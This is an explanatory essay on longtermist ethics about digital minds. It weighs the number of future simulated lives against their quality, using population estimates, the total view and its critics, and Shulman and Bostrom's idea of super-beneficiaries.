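# Quality and number of simulated lives in longtermist ethics

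## What are digital lives, and why might there be so many?

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Some longtermists think that most of the people who will ever live could be digital minds running on computers, and that they could vastly outnumber everyone born so far. Philosophers disagree about what would make such a future good. The number of these lives might matter, or the quality of each one, or both. The creators of simulated worlds would also have to decide whether to include ills such as disease.

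A digital mind is a mind that runs on computing hardware. Some could be emulations, which are working software copies of particular human brains, and engineers could design others from scratch. A simulated life is the life of a digital mind that lives in a virtual environment. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes the minds of biological creatures as a small part of the space of minds that AI could make possible.

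### Digital people

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives an example of a digital mind in the *Digital People FAQ* on his blog, Cold Takes. He asks readers to imagine a computer simulation of one specific person, who gets virtually hungry, notices the virtual weather and reads email on a virtual computer just as the original would. His example is the American football player Jerry Rice, who appeared as a crude figure in the video game Madden NFL 98. That figure ran, caught and dropped the ball roughly as Rice did, and later games came closer. Karnofsky imagines the designers improving the simulation until the simulated Rice jokes with his virtual children and files his virtual taxes exactly as the real one would. He thinks the simulated Rice would then have a mind that works just like the original's.

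A digital person would be software, so anyone with the hardware could copy them or run them at a different speed, and the designers of their environment could choose its rules. Nobody can make a digital person today. Neuroscientists cannot yet observe a brain closely enough to know what a simulation would have to reproduce, and Karnofsky guesses that this is the hard part. He suspects that existing computers might be powerful enough to run the simulation.

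### Would they be conscious, and would they count?

Suppose a digital person puts a hand on a virtual stove. The person receives signals that correspond to a burn, cries out, and jerks the hand away. The ethics of simulated lives depends on whether the person also feels pain. Writers on the subject mostly assume that digital minds can be conscious, that is, able to have experiences.

Karnofsky's main argument that an electronic brain could be conscious is a thought experiment in which a person's neurons are replaced, one at a time, with electronic devices that take in and send out the same signals. The person behaves exactly as before at every step. If experience faded along the way, the person ought at some point to notice and say so, but they never would, because the brain's outputs are unchanged. It would be very strange for experience to disappear while the person went on reporting it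 as vividly as ever, so Karnofsky concludes that the fully electronic brain is conscious too. He adds that a digital copy of himself, shown all the facts about its situation, would still insist that it was conscious, by the same reasoning that convinces him. This seems weaker support, since someone who thinks the copy feels nothing would expect it to insist just as firmly.

The neuron argument comes from David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind at New York University. *Digital people*, an essay on the blog Experience Machines, describes a serious objection from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Neurons are living cells that do much more than switch on and off. They take part in the diffusion of small molecules, and blood flow and gene regulation alter what they do. Electronic parts would not do all of this, so the patient would behave more and more differently as the replacement went on,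 contrary to what the thought experiment assumes. The essay replies that this objection counts against replacing parts in a living brain, but much less against simulating a whole brain with its chemistry included.

Godfrey-Smith also doubts that simulated chemistry would be enough for consciousness, because it might only represent the processes that matter. Chalmers (2024) replies in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* that the parts of a computer really affect one another, in patterns that can match those among neurons. He thinks the match need not be perfect, since brains are noisy and cannot rely on exact timing. He favors functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on the pattern of activity and not on the material, but he accepts that biological views are serious possibilities.

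In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Seth (2025) defends a version of biological naturalism in which consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He challenges the idea that computation is enough for consciousness. If he is right, even a perfect computer simulation of a person would not enjoy or suffer anything.

David Chalmers thinks that if simulated humans are conscious like us, they matter morally as we do. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), he says consciousness is the biggest thing that matters for moral status, a being's claim to count morally for its own sake. Characters in current video games run on simple algorithms, and most people think they feel nothing, so players may shoot them. But Chalmers expects that simulated brains with capacities equal to ours would be conscious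 like us. It would then be wrong to kill such people for convenience, or to create them and switch them off indiscriminately. Someone who accepts that they are conscious but denies that they matter as we do would have to say that being made of cells, or belonging to the human species, matters in itself.

In *Précis of Reality+*, a summary of his book on virtual worlds, Chalmers argues that a being has moral status if and only if it has some kind of consciousness. A conscious being without emotions would have full moral status, while a "zombie" that behaved like a human but experienced nothing would have none. (In the interview he was less sure about the zombie, and thought that intelligence or planning might matter morally to some degree without consciousness.) He also argues that life in a virtual world as complex as ours is worth roughly as much as life on a newly terraformed planet, which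 in turn is worth roughly as much as ordinary life.

### Welfare levels and the long term

Lives with equal moral status can still differ in how good they are. A life's welfare level is how good it is for the one who lives it. At the zero point, a life is neither good nor bad for that person. Above zero it is worth living, and below zero it is worse than no life at all. Philosophers disagree about what raises or lowers a life's welfare level. Chalmers describes two people who have exactly the same experiences and both believe their partners are faithful, but one of the two people is wrong. He thinks the deceived person's life goes worse. A hedonist, who counts only pleasure and pain, would say both lives have the same welfare level.

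Longtermists care about the welfare of people who will live a very long time from now. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) write in *Essays on Longtermism* that what we should do today may depend on effects thousands or even millions of years away. According to Plant in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill bases his case for longtermism on three premises: future people matter morally, there may be a great many of them, and people alive now can improve their lives. Most of the calculations in this literature concern the second premise, the number of future people.

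### Where the large numbers come from

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) gave an early and much-cited estimate of how many lives humanity loses for every century in which it fails to settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He took the supercluster to hold about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). On one estimate, advanced nanotechnology could use the energy of a star to perform 10⁴² computing operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ per second, and he thought that simulating enough of its surroundings would add little to that. Each star could then power 10²⁵ simulated human minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ every second.

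Bostrom also gave a figure for readers who doubt that minds can run on computers. If each star supported ten billion biological humans, the supercluster would hold 10²³ of them, and a second's delay would still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

He explicitly assumes that these lives would be worthwhile, and he calls the assumption weak. People commonly suppose that even present human lives are typically worth living, and a civilization able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least the minimal conditions for that. This argument puts the value of the lives above zero but doesn't establish how far above. It also shows only that such a civilization could give its members decent lives, not that it would choose to.

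Toby Newberry, writing for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, set out to estimate how many lives the future will hold in expectation, where Bostrom had asked how many it could hold. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, starts from energy instead of computing operations. His estimate for a civilization of digital minds that spreads through the Solar System and no further goes like this:

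1. One percent of the Sun's power output is about 10²⁴ watts. Newberry supposes that this much goes to running digital minds.
2. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. He supposes that computers could turn energy into conscious life at about the same rate.
3. Dividing 10²⁴ by 20 gives 5 × 10²², which he rounds up to 10²³ lives. He treats this as the number of lives per century.
4. The civilization might last anywhere from one million years, his estimate for a humanity that stays on Earth, to five billion, when the Sun leaves the main phase of its life. Treating every duration in between as equally likely gives an average of about 2.5 billion years, or 25 million centuries.
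5. Multiplying lives per century by centuries gives roughly 10³⁰ lives.

An estimate of 10³⁰ digital lives is some ten billion billion times the number of people who have ever lived, which is about 100 billion. The inputs are guesses, but an input that is wrong by a factor of ten changes the estimate by only one zero out of thirty. Newberry's and Bostrom's estimates are also closer than their headline figures suggest. Newberry calculates that a hundredth of one star's power could support 10²³ minds. All of its power would support 10²⁵, which is Bostrom's figure.

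The same method gives totals for smaller and larger civilizations. These are Newberry's rounded figures for six cases:

| Scenario | Lives per century | Centuries | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, biological | 10¹⁰ | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, digital | 10¹⁴ | 10⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System, biological | 10¹⁹ | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, digital | 10²³ | 10⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way, biological | 10²⁵ | 10¹¹ | 10³⁶ |
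| Milky Way, digital | 10³⁴ | 10¹¹ | 10⁴⁵ |

Some of the rounding is loose, as in the two Solar System rows, which both describe the same 25 million centuries. The biological figure for the Milky Way has a bigger problem. Newberry says he multiplied the Solar System's capacity by the number of stars in the galaxy, which is at least 100 billion, but that gives about 10³⁰ lives per century, not 10²⁵. This error accounts for most of digital life's apparent billionfold advantage in the galaxy. On his own method, the advantage is about ten-thousandfold everywhere. That is still large, but a reader who sides with Seth on consciousness would reduce the estimate by only that factor, and the number of future lives would still be enormous.

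Newberry assigns these lives no welfare level, so his total would be the same whether they were good or bad. He counts them in "human-life-equivalents" and assumes that this unit will continue to make moral sense over cosmic timescales.

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends the claim that our impact on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today. It counts non-biological descendants as "human" if their moral status is at least comparable to ours, and it gives two reasons why digital minds should raise the expected population. Digital minds would survive interstellar travel more easily than biological humans would, and many more of them could live around each star.

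Each total in the table holds only if its scenario occurs, so the expected number of lives is the sum of each total multiplied by the probability of its scenario. The largest scenarios make up almost all of that sum. On Newberry's figures, a one-in-ten-thousand chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill sympathize with readers who distrust arguments that depend on tiny chances of vast outcomes, so they use much lower numbers. They hold that any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, and they also test their argument with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The lowest estimate assumes zero probability of digital minds or space settlement, and it is still a thousand times the number of people who have ever lived.

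The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that the expected number of future people is not necessarily very large, even if Earth stays habitable for the next billion years, but in *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson finds a reply by Richard Chappell persuasive. In *Does digital or “traditional” sentience dominate in expectation?*, Vinding doubts that anyone can say with confidence whether digital or biological sentient beings will be more numerous.

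Greaves and MacAskill assume more than Bostrom does about the quality of future lives. When they argue that preventing human extinction would be enormously valuable, they suppose that people will on average have lives of "significantly positive welfare", well above zero. They do not claim to have shown this, and they consider what follows if it is false. If the continuation of civilization would be bad in expectation, reducing the risk of extinction would no longer be good. They think strong longtermism would still hold, because some choices made now, especially about advanced AI, could affect how well a huge future population lives without changing whether it exists.

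## Is the aim many lives or many good lives?

A future with Newberry's 10³⁰ digital lives could be wonderful or dreadful, depending on what those lives are like for the people living them. Longtermists who want a large future generally think that an additional life adds value only if it is good for the person living it, and that bad lives make the future worse. On this view, the best future would contain many exceptionally good lives.

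MacAskill's case for a large civilization depends on its people being well off. *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism* (Bramble, 2023) quotes the passage from *What We Owe the Future* in which he hopes that future civilization will be big. MacAskill writes that if its people are "sufficiently well-off", doubling its size or duration makes it twice as good.

### Multiplying number by welfare

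The simplest theory that supports this doubling is the total view, on which one population is better than another if its sum of welfare is greater. That sum is the number of lives multiplied by their average welfare:

total value = number of lives × average welfare

Suppose a trillion people live at an average welfare of +40, for a total of 4 × 10¹³. Doubling the population gives 8 × 10¹³, and so does raising the average to +80. A ten percent gain in population is worth as much as a ten percent gain in average welfare.

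Below zero this changes. The number of lives can't be negative but the average can, so quality alone determines whether the total is good or bad, and number determines only by how much. If the average is −40, every added life of that kind makes things worse. (A happy life would still raise the total, even in a miserable world, because each life contributes its own welfare level.)

Three imaginary worlds illustrate the arithmetic. The unit of welfare is arbitrary, but zero marks a life neither better nor worse than no life. A score of +90 stands for an exceptionally good life, +5 for a life barely worth living, and −1 for a life slightly worse than none.

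| World | Number of lives | Average welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10¹² | +90 | 9 × 10¹³ |
| B | 10¹³ | +5 | 5 × 10¹³ |
| C | 10¹⁴ | −1 | −10¹⁴ |

World A is the best of the three and has the fewest people. World C has a hundred times as many people as A and is the worst, even though each life there is only slightly bad. If A and C both existed, their combined total would be −10¹³, because the mild misery in C would outweigh the happiness in A.

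A beats B because its lives are on average eighteen times as good, while B has only ten times as many. B would win if its population doubled or if the average in A were only +45. On the total view, a larger number of lives can therefore make up for poor quality as long as the average stays above zero. This leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better.

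Small improvements in quality can also add a lot of value when the average is low. Raising everyone in A by one point would add as much value as 11 billion more lives at +90, a gain of about one percent. In B, the same increase would add as much as two trillion more lives at +5, a gain of twenty percent. Raising the average in C by two points, from −1 to +1, would add 2 × 10¹⁴, more than twice the total value of A.

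### Which factor varies more?

Whether people should work on the number of future lives or on their quality depends on how much each factor differs between the futures they could bring about, so the formula alone cannot settle it. They could choose only the quality if every available option led to about 10¹² lives, and only the number if future lives were sure to be about equally good.

The number of future lives seems to vary far more than their quality. Newberry's scenarios run from 10¹⁴ lives to 10⁴⁵, and nobody has proposed a comparable range for the welfare of a human-like life. But much of his range reflects uncertainty about what is possible, such as whether computers can support conscious minds, and no policy will change that. A civilization that settled the galaxy would face much the same energy limits whatever its values, but its values might determine whether its members flourished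 or suffered. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes between averting catastrophes such as extinction, which would leave the future with roughly zero value, and improving the futures in which humanity survives.

Estimating the two factors separately can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a decision gives equal chances of A and C. The expected number of lives is about 5 × 10¹³, and the average of the two worlds' welfare levels is +44.5. Multiplying these gives more than 2 × 10¹⁵, but the true expected value is half of A's total plus half of C's, or −5 × 10¹². The two results differ because almost all the people would live in C. Anyone who multiplies an expected population by a typical welfare level therefore has to assume that populous futures are about as good, per life, as small ones.

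### People as containers

Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written several attacks on longtermism, thinks this reasoning gets the relation between people and value backwards. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) writes that under the utilitarian theory that we should maximize total value, people are the "containers" of value and the goal is to make as many new happy people as possible. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres asks whether we should exist to maximize value or value should exist to benefit people, and believes that value should exist for people.

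If people are containers of value, one can replace another without loss as long as the amount of value stays the same. Torres compares the death of your best friend with the non-birth of "Jack", a merely possible person who would have been just as happy. Apart from the harm to those who survive your friend, the total view treats these as equal losses, but Torres considers them entirely different morally.

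In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), an essay in Current Affairs, Torres accuses longtermists of reducing morality to "an abstract numbers game" aimed at creating a vast population of simulated people. Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill in front of two buttons. One would save a million living people. The other would raise the probability that 10¹⁴ future people come to exist by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in a hundred million, which is worth a million lives in expectation. According to Torres, Greaves and MacAskill would have to flip a coin to choose.

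In *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, Read and Torres argue against trading quality of life for number of lives. They start with 100 people at a happiness level of 100, for a total of 10,000. Doubling everyone's happiness would raise the total to 20,000, while adding 20,000 people at a level of 1 would raise it to 30,000, so they say MacAskill should prefer adding the people. They think most of us would see at once that adding so many people with barely tolerable lives would not improve the world.

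### What the total view does and doesn't imply

Some of this criticism misdescribes its target. The total view ranks B below A even though B contains ten times as many happy people, so it does not aim at as many happy people as possible. It also values a simulated life at +90 the same as a biological life at +90. Bostrom counted simulated people because a star could power far more simulated minds than biological ones. Torres's own essay in Current Affairs quotes Bostrom's description of their lives as "rich and happy".

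The example with 20,000 extra people fairly challenges the total view, but it does not quite fit MacAskill's position. Plant explains that moral uncertainty leads MacAskill to a critical-level view, on which a life adds value only by the amount its welfare exceeds a set positive level. MacAskill sets this level low, but any level above 0.5 would make it better to double the happiness of the original 100 people than to add the extra people.

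The case of the two buttons is harder to answer. Bramble notes that MacAskill accepts moral side-constraints, such as a ban on violating people's rights, and gives extra weight to the interests of people alive now. Any extra weight would break the tie in favor of saving the million. But on Greaves and MacAskill's lowest reasonable estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, the second button is worth 10¹⁶ lives, so saving the million would be better only if present people had more than ten billion times the weight of future people. Wolfendale, in *The Weight of Forever*, a review of MacAskill's book, points out that in general, when the numbers are this large, future people's claims outweigh present people's even if steeply discounted.

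### Caring about each person

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell has given the fullest reply to the charge that utilitarians see people as containers. His chapter *The Mere Means Objection* (2023), in the utilitarianism textbook he wrote with MacAskill and Darius Meissner, addresses a related charge. *Value Receptacles* gives the example of Bob, who is in agony. One kind of utilitarian cares about Bob's pain only because it adds to the total pain in the universe, an attitude Chappell agrees is perverse. Another kind wants to relieve the pain because it is bad for Bob, and would stop trying if the pain somehow turned out to be good for him. She thinks happiness has value because it benefits people, which is the order of explanation that Torres wants.

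A utilitarian might treat people as interchangeable. Chappell imagines Connie, who has two poison victims and enough antivenom for one. Saving either would produce the same total welfare, so she feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell thinks she is making a deep moral mistake because she has only one ultimate desire, for the greatest total welfare. A better utilitarian would have a separate desire for each person's welfare. She would be torn between the victims, and whichever one she saved, she would regret the loss of the other for that person's sake.

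In a passage quoted in *Constitutive Instrumentality* (Chappell 2018), Seth Lazar objects that Connie's view is a straw man. He argues that total welfare is just everyone's welfare taken together, so anyone who values the total for its own sake must value its parts in the same way. Chappell's comparison with money seems to answer this. A person's wealth is just all their money, but hardly anyone cares about a particular bill.

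In *Separate people have independent value* (2025), Chappell turns the accusation back on the critics. He compares Amy, who separately wants every person to flourish, with Jim, who wants only that the worst-off person be better off. Jim stops caring about someone's suffering as soon as he finds someone who suffers more. Amy is more troubled when five people are tortured than when one is, because each of the five matters to her. Chappell concludes that respect for separate people requires adding up their welfare. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that numbers never matter, but a weaker one to critics who, unlike Jim, would save five people over one while denying that many small benefits can outweigh one terrible harm.

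The reply also concerns attitudes more than choices. Connie and Amy would rank A, B and C in the same order and would value the two buttons alike. Amy is a better person because she would feel the losses that Connie ignores, but that gives someone who objects to what the total view recommends no reason to stop objecting.

Chappell does change the recommendations in the case of death. Most people would not want someone killed in the prime of life and replaced by someone slightly happier. He suggests that death is bad partly because it thwarts a person's plans and projects, not only because it prevents future happiness. On this view, deleting a digital person to run a slightly happier one could make the world worse. A utilitarian who counts only pleasure and pain cannot treat thwarted plans as a further harm, and would have to approve of the swap if it had no other effects.

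### People who may never exist

Nearly all the simulated people in longtermist calculations are merely possible, so the objection that people are being treated as mere containers for value still largely applies. Someone can want an existing person to flourish for that person's sake, but can't want a simulated person to exist for that person's sake if there may never be any such person. Chappell concedes that concern for merely possible people must be "impersonal" in a sense. He thinks it need not reduce to a single desire for a larger total, since someone can separately hope that Bill has a happy child and that Max does. But he is unsure whether it is wrong to be indifferent about whether the 100th child born in 2500 will be a boy or a girl.

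He adds that if distant future people really are interchangeable, no moral theory can avoid the problem. This seems too quick, because the problem matters little for a theory on which nobody has a reason to create happy people, and much more for one on which the chance to create 10³⁸ of them could outweigh almost anything else.

MacAskill argues from symmetry that creating a happy person is good. It is bad to bring a life of pure agony into existence, and he thinks that any good argument for this would also support the claim that it is good to bring a flourishing life into existence. Wolfendale reports another of his arguments, against the view that creating a person with a good life is neither better nor worse than creating nobody. If a woman with a vitamin deficiency conceives now, her child will suffer from migraines. If she takes supplements first, she will have a different child without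 them. On the neutral view, each child is exactly as good an outcome as no child, so the two must be as good as each other, even though she clearly ought to wait.

Kieran Setiya, whom Wolfendale cites, rejects the step from "neither better nor worse" to "exactly as good". Becoming a poet may be neither better nor worse than becoming a philosopher, but it doesn't follow that being an unemployed philosopher is as good as being an employed one. Wolfendale prefers a conditional duty, on which the woman may choose whether to have a child, but ought to avoid the migraines if she has one. Applied to simulated people, such a duty would give no reason to create A, but a strong reason to ensure that anyone created lived well. Quality would matter a great deal, and number would hardly matter unless the lives were bad. In *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Bykvist and Campbell (2025) note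 that philosophers have found it surprisingly difficult to defend the underlying asymmetry, on which there is reason not to create unhappy people but no reason to create happy ones.

Bramble accepts the symmetry but draws the opposite conclusion. He imagines a wand that creates trillions of happy beings in a part of the universe so remote that nobody will ever have contact with them. If each happy life had value in itself, putting the wand down would be extraordinarily bad, but he thinks it isn't bad at all. He argues that creating people doesn't benefit them, because they would not otherwise have existed in a worse state. By the same reasoning, creating miserable people doesn't harm them. Waving a wand that creates miserable people would reveal something dreadful about the person who waved it, but would not in itself make the world worse.

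On Bramble's view, someone who brought C into existence would have a terrible character, and the suffering of its people would be terrible once they existed, but creating them would not have been bad in itself. It is easier to believe that there is some reason to wave the happiness wand than that creating 10¹⁴ lives worse than no life at all is not intrinsically bad.

### Refusing to maximize

Other critics object to maximizing either factor. Wolfendale argues that MacAskill starts with obligations to people and slides into ranking whole states of the world by a single measure of well-being. The obvious way to maximize such a measure would be to design the best possible bearer of well-being and fill the universe with copies. MacAskill is now troubled by this himself, according to the Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*. Wolfendale doubts that there is a best possible life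 or a best possible painting. Artists keep discovering new ways for a work to be good, and future people might do the same with their lives.

If he is right, nobody can assign precise welfare levels to very different kinds of lives. This is a serious problem for the comparison between A and B, which depends on whether the lives in A are more than ten times as good. It matters less for the comparison with C, because a person doesn't need a common scale for every kind of excellence to prefer a small flourishing population to a huge one whose members would be better off never having lived.

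The philosopher Eric Schliesser argues in *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that* (2023) that calculating the size and quality of populations encourages an unhealthy interest in other people's children. Past enthusiasts for such calculations worried about the children of the poor, the Irish and the Jews, and the subject has repeatedly become entangled with eugenics. Schliesser thinks MacAskill does better at first sight because MacAskill writes mainly about size. A longtermist who insists on quality is therefore more exposed to this objection than one who only wants more people.

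Schliesser grants that ignoring the subject is in effect also a population policy. The designers of simulated people would have even less room to stay neutral, because they would choose what kinds of minds to run and what kinds of worlds to put them in. They would need some standard of a good life, and they could not consult the people who had to live by it beforehand.

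## How good could a digital life be, and at what cost in numbers?

Designers of simulated lives could judge what makes a life good by one of three main theories of wellbeing. Hedonists count only pleasure and pain. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists think that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, make a life better in their own right, even if they bring the person no pleasure.

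People seldom need to choose between these theories today. Money, education and health are useful under all three, and friendship and knowledge usually make people happier too. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay on how easily the future could fall short of its potential, argues that this agreement would probably break down once engineers could design new kinds of beings. They could build "happiness machines" that are blissful but never grow or decide anything for themselves. An objective-list theorist might say that a future full of them had lost almost everything of value. If hedonism is true, though, a civilization of simulated scholars, artists and friends could be a huge waste, because the same computers could have run happiness machines.

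### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism is the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine. Your body lies in a tank while the machine gives you the experiences of a very successful life. If experience were all that mattered, you should enter. In his Future of Life Institute interview, Chalmers recalls a survey of professional philosophers in which about 15 percent said they would enter and 70-odd percent said they would not.

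Chalmers thinks many people are wrong to take the experience machine as a model of virtual reality in general, which would make it an argument against simulated lives as well. Life in the machine follows a script, so you experience becoming world champion without having done anything to bring it about. Even ordinary video games give players some control, and he expects virtual worlds to become more open-ended. You are also presumably the only conscious being in the machine, whereas many people can share a virtual world, form real relationships and gain knowledge there. He finds it hard to see what a virtual life must in principle lack.

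He allows some possible exceptions. A virtual life is somewhat removed from nature, though so are many city dwellers' lives. Present virtual bodies are primitive and offer nothing like real eating, drinking or sex. A virtual world also might not have genuine births and deaths until its inhabitants were themselves digital. Virtual lives could range from wonderful to awful, as physical lives do, and he doesn't claim that they would generally be good.

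Chalmers mostly discusses biological people who visit virtual worlds. A digital mind that began in one would be better placed in some ways, since it would not have to leave behind a family or a physical body. But his defense doesn't extend to the happiness machines, because it relies on showing that a virtual life can include the achievements and relationships missing from Nozick's tank, and the machines lack those too. A hedonist could reply that people refuse the tank partly because they are attached to their existing lives, which is no reason against creating a blissful mind with no other life to lose. This may explain some of the refusals, but not why many people would be sorry to learn that they had spent their whole lives in the tank.

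### Super-beneficiaries

Nozick also imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains so much more from other people's sacrifices than they lose that utilitarians would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom think some digital minds could fit this description. They prefer the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. They describe nine ways digital minds might become super-beneficiaries, some by having better lives and others by needing fewer resources.

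Reproduction, the first on their list, arguably does neither. A few digital minds could become billions as fast as people could build the hardware for the copies. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* (Mathers, 2022), David Mathers objects that a huge population of digital minds would produce a lot of wellbeing, but that this doesn't show that they get more of it out of each unit of resources. Rapid copying might also lead to enormous numbers of very short lives, because owners could delete an "obsolete" mind and immediately replace it with the newest edition. Shulman and Bostrom note that if death is bad in itself, and not just because it prevents further life, this turnover would cause more of that harm per year lived.

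A low cost of living would increase efficiency. A digital mind doesn't need food or a house, and virtual goods are cheap. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of an energy budget that could sustain either one human for a month or ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Mathers complains that they offer little evidence that digital subsistence will be cheaper, beyond an allusion to falling hardware prices. He thinks people who speculate about the future commonly assume this, and that someone should check it.

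Digital minds could also run faster. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind with enough hardware might think thousands or even millions of times faster than a human, and fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom argue for counting experienced years rather than calendar years. But running a mind twice as fast takes about twice the hardware, at least until speeds approach the limits of the technology, so a thousandfold speedup takes about as much hardware as running a thousand minds at the original speed. Speed would therefore be a very good use of a digital mind's money, since it would give that mind more life, but it does little to increase the total amount of life that a given stock of computers can support. Speed matters more on person-affecting views, which give priority to making existing people better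 off, because the extra years go to a mind that already exists.

Two of the routes concern pleasure. Human pleasures are hard to sustain. We enjoy food less as our hunger fades, and boredom and tolerance reduce our enjoyment of almost anything we repeat. Natural selection left us with these limits because they helped our ancestors reproduce. Designers could loosen them, so that a digital mind spent far more of its time enjoying itself and far less of it in pain. Mathers worries that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it. A hedonist could accept this, because the mind would still have an enormous surplus of pleasure over pain. But if the best lives contain a balance of different goods, a capacity for boredom is useful because it gives the mind more reason to move on from one good to the next.

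The idea that digital minds could feel pleasures beyond the human range is more speculative. Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution probably made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, but no single meal or sexual encounter can gain it nearly as much. An engineered mind wouldn't have this history, so its pleasures might be as intense as the worst human agony. Mathers doubts that maximum intensity can differ between conscious minds at all, because it is very hard to say what would make one individual's pleasure stronger than another's. A commenter replied that if one person's worst pain is 20 times as intense as their best pleasure, and another's is 40 times as intense, then the two people can't have both the same maximum pain and the same maximum pleasure. Mathers conceded that this probably defeats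 the simple version of his proposal, but the wider problem of comparing welfare between very different minds remains.

For desire theorists, an easy way to give a digital mind a good life is to give it desires that are trivial to satisfy. It might want only that there be at least fourteen stars, or that someone press a particular red button at least once. On some versions of the theory, the mind wouldn't even have to be conscious, because having a desire is just a matter of how a goal-directed system behaves. Most people will find this implausible, and many desire theorists agree. Some exclude unreasonable desires, such as an obsession with counting all the blades of grass on the lawns of Princeton. Others count only desires that the person endorses, or that come with the right feelings. Shulman and Bostrom think designers could meet these conditions by creating minds that want love, knowledge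 and achievement, and putting them in virtual worlds where these are easy to get. That seems right, but such a mind would have a life much like the one an objective-list theorist recommends, and satisfying its desires would take more resources than pressing a red button.

The other route is to make desires stronger. The standard theory of utility defines the strength of a desire only in relation to the same person's other desires. Multiplying all of someone's utilities by a thousand doesn't change their choices, so the larger numbers aren't evidence that they want anything more than other people do. Some philosophers have proposed scales that give every agent equal weight, which would mostly rule out super-beneficiaries whose desires are stronger. But on such a scale, a digital thermostat might count for as much as a person. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that emotional coloring or psychological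 complexity could help to measure strength. Mathers says, fairly, that this does little to show that digital minds could have superhumanly strong desires.

Many of the goods on objective lists have no obvious limit at the human level. A digital mind could know more than any human and maintain more deep friendships for much longer. It might start life with extensive moral knowledge and perfect motivation, and so never do anything wrong. On one account, the greatest achievements are those that require the most elaborate plans, with each part divided into further parts, and a digital mind could pursue such plans without losing motivation or focus. Mathers asks whether a mind built to excel at one of these goods would have much of the others, since a tireless achiever might be a poor friend. This is a warning to designers, but nothing he says rules out a mind that is superhuman in several ways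 at once.

The last route is to change the size of the mind. Large parts of the human brain seem to contribute little to wellbeing. Much of the cortex processes high-resolution vision, for example, but blind people appear to be just as aware as anyone else. Designers could leave such parts out to save computing power. They could also build minds much smaller or much larger than ours, if that produced more welfare with the same computing power.

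Several of the nine routes work only if a particular theory of wellbeing is true, so the routes are less independent than their number suggests. But a low cost of living would help on any of the three theories, and each theory also has at least one route of its own. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that super-beneficiaries would very likely be feasible for a technologically mature civilization. This seems plausible if digital minds can be conscious and are not unexpectedly expensive to run.

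### Quality and quantity on a fixed budget

Suppose a civilization has 3,000 units of computing power for digital lives. It can run modest lives at a welfare level of +5, which need 1 unit each, or excellent lives at +60, which need more. Under the total view, the civilization should run whichever kind produces more welfare per unit, so the choice depends on how many units an excellent life needs.

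| Kind of life | Welfare level | Cost per life | Number of lives | Total welfare | Welfare per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | +5 | 1 | 3,000 | 15,000 | 5 |
| Excellent, at a low price | +60 | 10 | 300 | 18,000 | 6 |
| Excellent, at a high price | +60 | 15 | 200 | 12,000 | 4 |

An excellent life has twelve times the welfare of a modest one, so on the total view it is a better use of resources whenever it takes less than twelve times as much to support. With 3,000 units of resources, a civilization can support 3,000 modest lives at 1 unit each. If an excellent life takes 10 units, the civilization can instead support 300 excellent lives, which is better on the total view. If an excellent life takes 15 units, it can support only 200, and the 3,000 modest lives are better.

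The average view favors the excellent lives whichever of the two amounts of resources they require. A critical-level view with its level set at +2 counts each modest life as worth 3 and each excellent life as worth 58. If excellent lives require the larger amount, they yield about 3.9 per unit of resources, compared with 3 for modest lives, so this view favors them too. In this example, any critical level above about 1.1 reverses the total view's preference for modest lives.

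Nobody knows how a digital mind's welfare would depend on the resources needed to run it. Shulman and Bostrom consider what would follow if welfare grew more slowly than resource use, for instance with its square root. A mind that used a hundred times the resources would then be only ten times as well off, and a hundred small minds using the same resources would have ten times its welfare in total. The best use of a fixed amount of resources would be a vast number of tiny minds, perhaps as simple as an insect's. If welfare grew faster than resource use, the best use would be a few giant minds. Minds of roughly human size would be best only if there were a threshold or kink in the relationship near that size, which Shulman and Bostrom think would be a suspicious coincidence.

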